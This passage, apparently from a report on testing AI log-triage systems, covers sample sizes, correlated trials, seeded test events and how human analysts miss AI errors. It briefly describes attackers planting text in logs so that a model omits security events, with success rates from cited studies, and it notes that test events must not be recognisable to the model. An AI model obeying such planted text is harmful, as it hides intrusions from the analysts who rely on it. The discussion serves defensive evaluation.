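Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3 ÷ *n* for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives an exact expression that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, 300 events without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to log summaries, because a team that scores them loosely can get a perfect result by overlooking misses.

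Only decisive events count toward *n*, however many log lines surround them. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a standard formula to choose a sample of 385 log messages, 4 of which were threats. Even a model that caught all four could have a true miss rate of 53%.

The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work here, because it gives a margin of zero when there are no misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that kind of formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred items. A single miss widens the range considerably. In the second scenario in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, their system missed one of 20 attack alerts, or 5%, but by the same standard the true rate could be as high as about 22%.

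### When 300 trials are worth 13

These limits assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the team reaches 300 trials by making 30 versions of each of ten attacks, with different usernames and times. If the model doesn't recognize one of the attacks, it will probably miss most of that attack's 30 versions. Placing 300 different attacks in the same day's logs causes a similar problem, because one unusually noisy server that day could affect every search.

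Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with math problems generated from templates. When each of 100 problems came from its own template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time contained it only 51% of the time.

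Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials from each source and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives a rough count of how many independent trials they are worth. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for the math templates. If versions of an attack were that similar, the design effect for 30 versions of each would be

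1 + 29 × 0.74 ≈ 22.5,

and the 300 trials would be worth about 13. A perfect result would then allow a miss rate of about 20% instead of 1%. With 100 attacks and three versions of each, the same 300 trials would be worth about 121, and the limit would be 2.4%.

Nobody knows what ρ is for log triage. Coding tasks from the same software project had a median ρ of 0.034 in Qiu's data, and at that value even the ten-attack test would put an upper bound of about 2% on the miss rate. A team can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because all the results are the same. It would need an earlier pilot in which the system missed some events. Without one, the cautious choice is to treat each attack as a single trial, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains is correct when versions always succeed or fail together.

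Published results can also rest on fewer independent cases than their totals suggest. *NetInjectBench* reports no unsafe actions in 240 trials of its best defense, which puts an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. Those trials were 80 scenarios, each run on three models. If the models always behaved alike, only 80 trials would be independent and the limit would be 4.6%. *Secops-es-benchmark* has 54 fixed questions, but its five intrusions together form a single attack from start to finish.

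### Repeated runs

A model can report an event in one run and omit it in the next, so each case needs several runs. Five runs of one case still count as one case, so the team should first work out how often the system loses each event, then average those rates over events.

Each event's loss rate matters as well as the average. If the system loses one event in all five runs and another in only one, rerunning the summary will help only with the second. If the second event's loss rate is 20% per run and the runs are independent, three summaries would all omit it less than 1% of the time, at three times the cost. The first event needs a different filter, search or rule.

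### Why an average doesn't limit an attacker

More trials give a better estimate of accidental loss because ordinary intruders, unlike attackers who plant text, don't choose their records to suit the team's model. Suppose a benchmark contains ten planted texts, one of which always hides the event while the others never do. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who happens to use the effective text succeeds every time. Thousands more trials with the same ten texts would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

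In Pandey and Bhujang's tests with structured output, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, but the worst combination of planted text and task succeeded 38% of the time. A combination they didn't try might succeed more often. Runs with planted text therefore show only the minimum damage an attacker could do, while clean runs can put an upper limit on accidental loss.

For this reason, the team should report the result for the worst type of planted text alongside the average. If the system is important enough, the team can also hire authorized testers who adapt their attempts to the system's answers, in line with CAISI's advice.

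### Retesting after a change

An acceptance test applies only to the configuration the team tested. Tsegai and colleagues ran their improved system with each of five downloadable models on the same 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. They changed only the model.

| Model | Attack alerts passed to an analyst | Share of passed alerts that were attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 10.4% |
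| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 63.5% |

The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Size was a poor guide to performance. Qwen3.5 9B missed 4 of the 54 attack alerts, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 21.

A new prompt, parser, filter or log format can also change the results, so each change needs a retest on the same cases. The results should be compared case by case, because totals can stay the same when individual results change. Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-4.1 had the same numbers of hits, misses and false alarms on these alerts but disagreed on two of them.

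McNemar's test, which Tsegai and colleagues used to compare designs, uses only the cases where two versions differ. For example, an update might lose 12 events that the old version kept and keep 3 that the old version lost. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so this result is a reason to delay the update.

Teams also need to set aside some test cases that they don't use while adjusting the system. If they rewrite the prompt until it passes all 300 cases, the score no longer predicts performance on new ones. Tsegai and colleagues used 170 separate alerts for adjustments and finalized the prompts before scoring.

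### Seeded events in production

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend introducing AI agents gradually, with clearly defined pilots, according to DIGIT. A pilot can run in "shadow mode", in which the tool works beside the analysts without acting and the team compares their conclusions. IT Brief UK reports advice to spend the first weeks this way and to look for missed threats as well as false alarms. Shadow mode uses live data, but it can't reveal an event that both the tool and the analysts missed. The team can detect such misses by seeding the data with events it already knows about.

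Security teams already plant artificial events to test fixed detection rules. *Synthetics* (Hutelmyer, 2022) describes a method from the retailer Target in which a program regularly sends artificial records to the log collector, and each test fails if no alert appears within a set time. Google Cloud's *Verify data ingestion with test rules* describes a simpler test, in which an administrator adds a harmless marker to a machine's settings and checks that a built-in rule raises an alert. This test confirms that records arrive, but not that the system can recognize an attack.

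Artificial records may bypass the transfer from the original machine to the SIEM, which GitLab (2026) calls one of the most error-prone stages. Datadog Security Labs recommends reproducing the attack and checking for the resulting alert. GitLab automated this approach with a program that runs simulated attacks, such as resetting an administrator's password, at random times every week in a staging environment, a working copy of the service. Before each test, the program registers the alerts it expects, then matches incoming alerts to them by time, account or address, and detection rule. This matching keeps staff from treating the test as a real incident, and the program messages the team if an expected alert is missing.

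GitLab's checks cover only the rules and the delivery of alerts. To test AI triage, a team would also check the summary and score the event as in the acceptance test. The model must not be able to tell that the event is a test. GitLab's default test account is named as a test account, which makes no difference to a fixed rule but could change how a language model treats the record. The team should therefore use ordinary-looking test accounts and keep the list of expected tests in a separate system that the model can't read. That system should match events to the list narrowly, because it would dismiss any real attack that matched. Planted text should stay in the isolated copy.

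The more events the team seeds, the sooner it is likely to notice a problem. If an update makes the system lose half of all decisive events, one test a week has a 94% chance of revealing it within four weeks. Smaller declines take longer to find. If the loss rate rises from 1% to 10%, daily tests still have about a 20% chance of showing no miss in the first 15 days. A year of weekly tests without a miss would put an upper limit of about 5.6% on the loss rate, while a year of daily tests without a miss would put the limit below 1%. Both limits assume that the tests are independent, so a team that runs the same few scripts all year has much weaker evidence.

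## What human analysts catch

The tests in the last section measure how many decisive events reach an analyst. Nearly every study of AI triage also recommends human review, which works only if people notice the model's mistakes. Tsegai and colleagues, for instance, present their system as support for analysts and advise that people review high-impact decisions. One controlled trial has measured how often analysts correct a wrong verdict on an item they can see, but no one appears to have measured how often they notice that a summary of logs leaves out an attack.

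### Why a missing event is hard to notice

Suppose a summary wrongly reports that the backup-admin account logged in from an office computer. An analyst who doubts this can look up the login and find the outside address. If the summary never mentions the account, it gives the analyst no reason to look. To find the omission, the analyst would have to suspect the account already or read the logs, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

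Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation has found that this bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. The second effect is the relevant one when a summary omits an event, but the research used older automated systems without AI.

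People notice some omissions in AI summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, by Lin and colleagues, 10 physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. That count excludes any omissions the physicians overlooked. Physicians also know to expect certain items in a chart, such as a list of allergies, whereas an analyst has no particular reason to expect an intrusion in today's logs.

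To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers have to plant the errors themselves. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who asked 20 physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reports. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

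Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This seems to contradict the idea that omissions are harder to catch, but the experiment used only four faulty drafts and could easily have missed a difference. Omissions are probably harder to catch in log summaries, because an analyst can't reread a million records the way a physician can reread a patient's message in seconds. More worryingly, the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, even with so little to read.

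### Analysts working with language models

The longest study of analysts in a working SOC took place at eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' systems. *LLMs in the SOC: An Empirical Study* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 volunteers sent to GPT-4 over 10 months. Ndichu and colleagues report that about 31% of the queries involved understanding, analyzing or writing commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. Most exchanges were short, and a few analysts accounted for much of the use.

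GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, so analysts had to supply anything they wanted explained. An analyst who pastes in a suspicious command has already seen it, so a bad explanation can't hide it. The analyst is in a much weaker position when an agent reads the logs first and reports only what it rates as important, because the analyst may never see the events it leaves out. Singh and colleagues studied only what analysts asked, so they give no figures for speed, accuracy or missed events.

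*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs, for whom over-reliance on AI was a central concern. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Using a model to write reports is also risky, because the report may leave out important events.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a SOC, summarizes an earlier experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked with the model, they spent less effort and produced more readable and consistent summaries. This supports involving analysts before the summary is finished, because helping to write it requires them to look at some of the evidence.

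Microsoft tested its own product, Security Copilot, by randomly giving some IT administrators access to it for tasks such as finding out why a user couldn't sign in (Bono and Xu, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*). Those with access were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time. Their free-form answers included about two and a half times as many relevant facts, which suggests that AI can improve coverage. But these results are averages over all the tasks, and they don't show what happened when Copilot was wrong. The participants also managed computers and accounts rather than looking for intruders.

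### When the AI's verdict was deliberately wrong

A later Microsoft trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), did test this. In it, 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. One group of 56 saw the AI agent's verdict and a short explanation, and a control group of 52 had no AI. A third group received the emails in the agent's order, with those it classified as malicious first, but didn't know that an AI was involved. The analysts earned between $15 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email was worth four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

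The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. To make a malicious email look safe, he changed the verdict and used an explanation from a similar harmless email. Each analyst who saw the verdicts received one malicious email labeled safe and one harmless email labeled malicious.

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts wrong with the verdict | Analysts wrong without AI |
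|---|---|---|
| Malicious, called malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, called safe | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, called safe | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, called malicious | 54% | 48% |

When the AI wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the email as those working without AI. This happened even though Bono had told them that about 5% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

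Each set of 25 emails contained five malicious ones, and the AI had labeled four of them correctly. Analysts caught an average of 4 × 0.88 + 0.54 ≈ 4.1 of the five with the AI's verdicts and 4 × 0.82 + 0.83 ≈ 4.1 without them. When analysts read every email, the AI made almost no difference to how many malicious ones they caught. It reduced false alarms from about seven per analyst to three, but it also made analysts less likely to catch the malicious email it had missed, which is the kind of error human review is supposed to catch.

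The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Analysts who saw the verdicts always received the wrongly cleared email after the five that the AI had called malicious, while the control group received theirs in random order. The third group's error rates could have helped separate the two effects, but the published comparison omits them. The invented mistakes may also have been easier to catch than real ones. The control group missed the emails used for these mistakes no more often than other malicious emails, but an email that fools a real AI may be more likely to fool a person too.

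Microsoft's headline figure is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts read only the emails it labels malicious. With the error rates built into the experiment and a higher share of malicious emails, the multiple is 3.1. Most of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent labels safe. Bono argues that the product should close those emails itself, since analysts tend to agree with it anyway.

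Analysts caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails, and they would catch none if the product closed them. Suppose about 840 reported emails include 100 malicious ones, roughly the share in Microsoft's sample, and an agent flags 80 of those along with 20 harmless emails. The remaining 740 include 20 malicious emails, and analysts who read them all would catch about 11. They would read nearly 70 emails for each malicious one they caught, which may be too much for ordinary phishing but worthwhile for an alert about an administrator's account.

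Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, also gave participants misleading recommendations, in a simulated SOC. They report that people who received good advice early on often began to accept it almost automatically, while those who saw early mistakes remained suspicious even after the advice improved. Participants also accepted confident wording more readily than cautious wording. The evidence is weak because the researchers don't report the number of participants or the rate of missed attacks, and some participants weren't SOC analysts. They also say that everyone received the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how participants' early experiences could have differed.

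### Putting the evidence in front of the reviewer

Showing the raw records beside the summary can help a reviewer. Singh and colleagues recommend giving analysts evidence rather than recommendations during investigations. If a summary covers one alert with a handful of records, the reviewer should be able to spot a wrong address or a missing login, provided the text isn't hidden behind an extra click, as the planted text in Gemini Cloud Assist was. This helps much less when the summary covers a whole day, because nobody can read a million records.

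A long summary is easier to check when each statement links to the record behind it. Earlier research summarized by Liu and Gao found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link can cut a search of several minutes to a few seconds. But links only help analysts check whether the statements are faithful to the records. They don't reveal omitted events, which have no statement to link from.

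A system can also list important records that the summary doesn't mention. Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR does this for patients' charts. In a SOC, the reviewer might see "administrator login from outside address, not mentioned", which gives them a specific event to check. The list leaves out any event that the software classifies as unimportant.

A list of suspected omissions may also contain many false leads. In the audit of commercial note-taking systems that accompanied Fox and colleagues' study, only 6.1% of suspected omissions were confirmed, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. At that rate, a reviewer would check about 16 suspected omissions to find a real one.

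### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict

Another design has someone judge the alert before seeing the AI's conclusion. Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance, though Singh and colleagues note that delaying the AI's answer may make people rely on it too little. In Bono's trial, the AI wrongly cleared some malicious emails. Analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. But the analysts without AI also called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for the other group, so a second reviewer would probably create more work for the team.

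The second reviewer needs to start from the original alert and records, because someone who starts from the AI's summary may miss whatever it left out, even if they haven't seen the AI's verdict. Tsegai and colleagues found something similar with AI reviewers. A model reviewing its own conclusion in the same conversation could introduce new errors, so their improved system evaluates each conclusion in a separate conversation.

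To check a summary for omissions, a reviewer could examine one machine's logs for an hour and list the important events before opening the AI's summary of the same records. Any event on the list but not in the summary is a possible omission. Few teams could do this every day for every machine. A survey cited by Fuchs found that two-thirds of SOC teams already can't keep up with their alerts.

### Reading a sample of dismissed alerts

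An analyst can look for an AI system's mistakes by reading some of the alerts it dismisses. Suppose the system dismisses 5,000 alerts a day and the analyst reads a random 2%, or 100 alerts. At a minute each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. If one of the 5,000 is a real attack, there is a 2% chance that the analyst reads it.

The analyst also has to recognize the attack. At the rates in Bono's trial, the chance of catching it falls to about 1.7% if the analyst hasn't seen the AI's verdict and 1.1% if they have. If the system wrongly dismissed one attack every day, the team would need about five weeks to have a 50% chance of catching at least one, even if the analyst recognized every attack they reviewed.

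Reading dismissals at random is better at revealing a system that fails often. If 100 of the 5,000 dismissals were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include at least one mistake 87% of the time. In Canale's simulation, the models closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, so someone reading closed alerts at random would soon have found one of these mistakes. Real attacks are much rarer. A team that reads 3,000 random dismissals in a month and finds no mistakes can put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the error rate, but with 5,000 dismissals a day, that still allows up to five missed attacks a day.

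Sampling by risk works better than random sampling when wrong dismissals are concentrated in a group the team can identify. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 alerts involve administrator accounts or critical servers, and a wrongly dismissed attack has a 50% chance of being among them. Reading 100 of those 500 gives a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) of selecting it, compared with 2% for reading 100 of all 5,000 at random. If the group contains only 5% of the wrong dismissals, the chance falls to 1%, which is worse than random.

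The AI's search history can help identify such a group. In the first five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, roughly a fifth of dismissals came after searches that returned no records, but these included 35% of all wrong dismissals. Someone who read only those dismissals would have found mistakes about 1.7 times as often as someone reading dismissals at random. Canale's results suggest another group, alerts that the model closed because of an explanation an outsider could have written.

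An analyst who reads only high-risk alerts will miss any attack outside that group, so part of the sample should stay random. The risk score, like the fixed rules described earlier, should rely on fields that outsiders can't fill in. In the example, reading 80 high-risk alerts and 20 of the others still gives about an 8% chance of selecting the attack.
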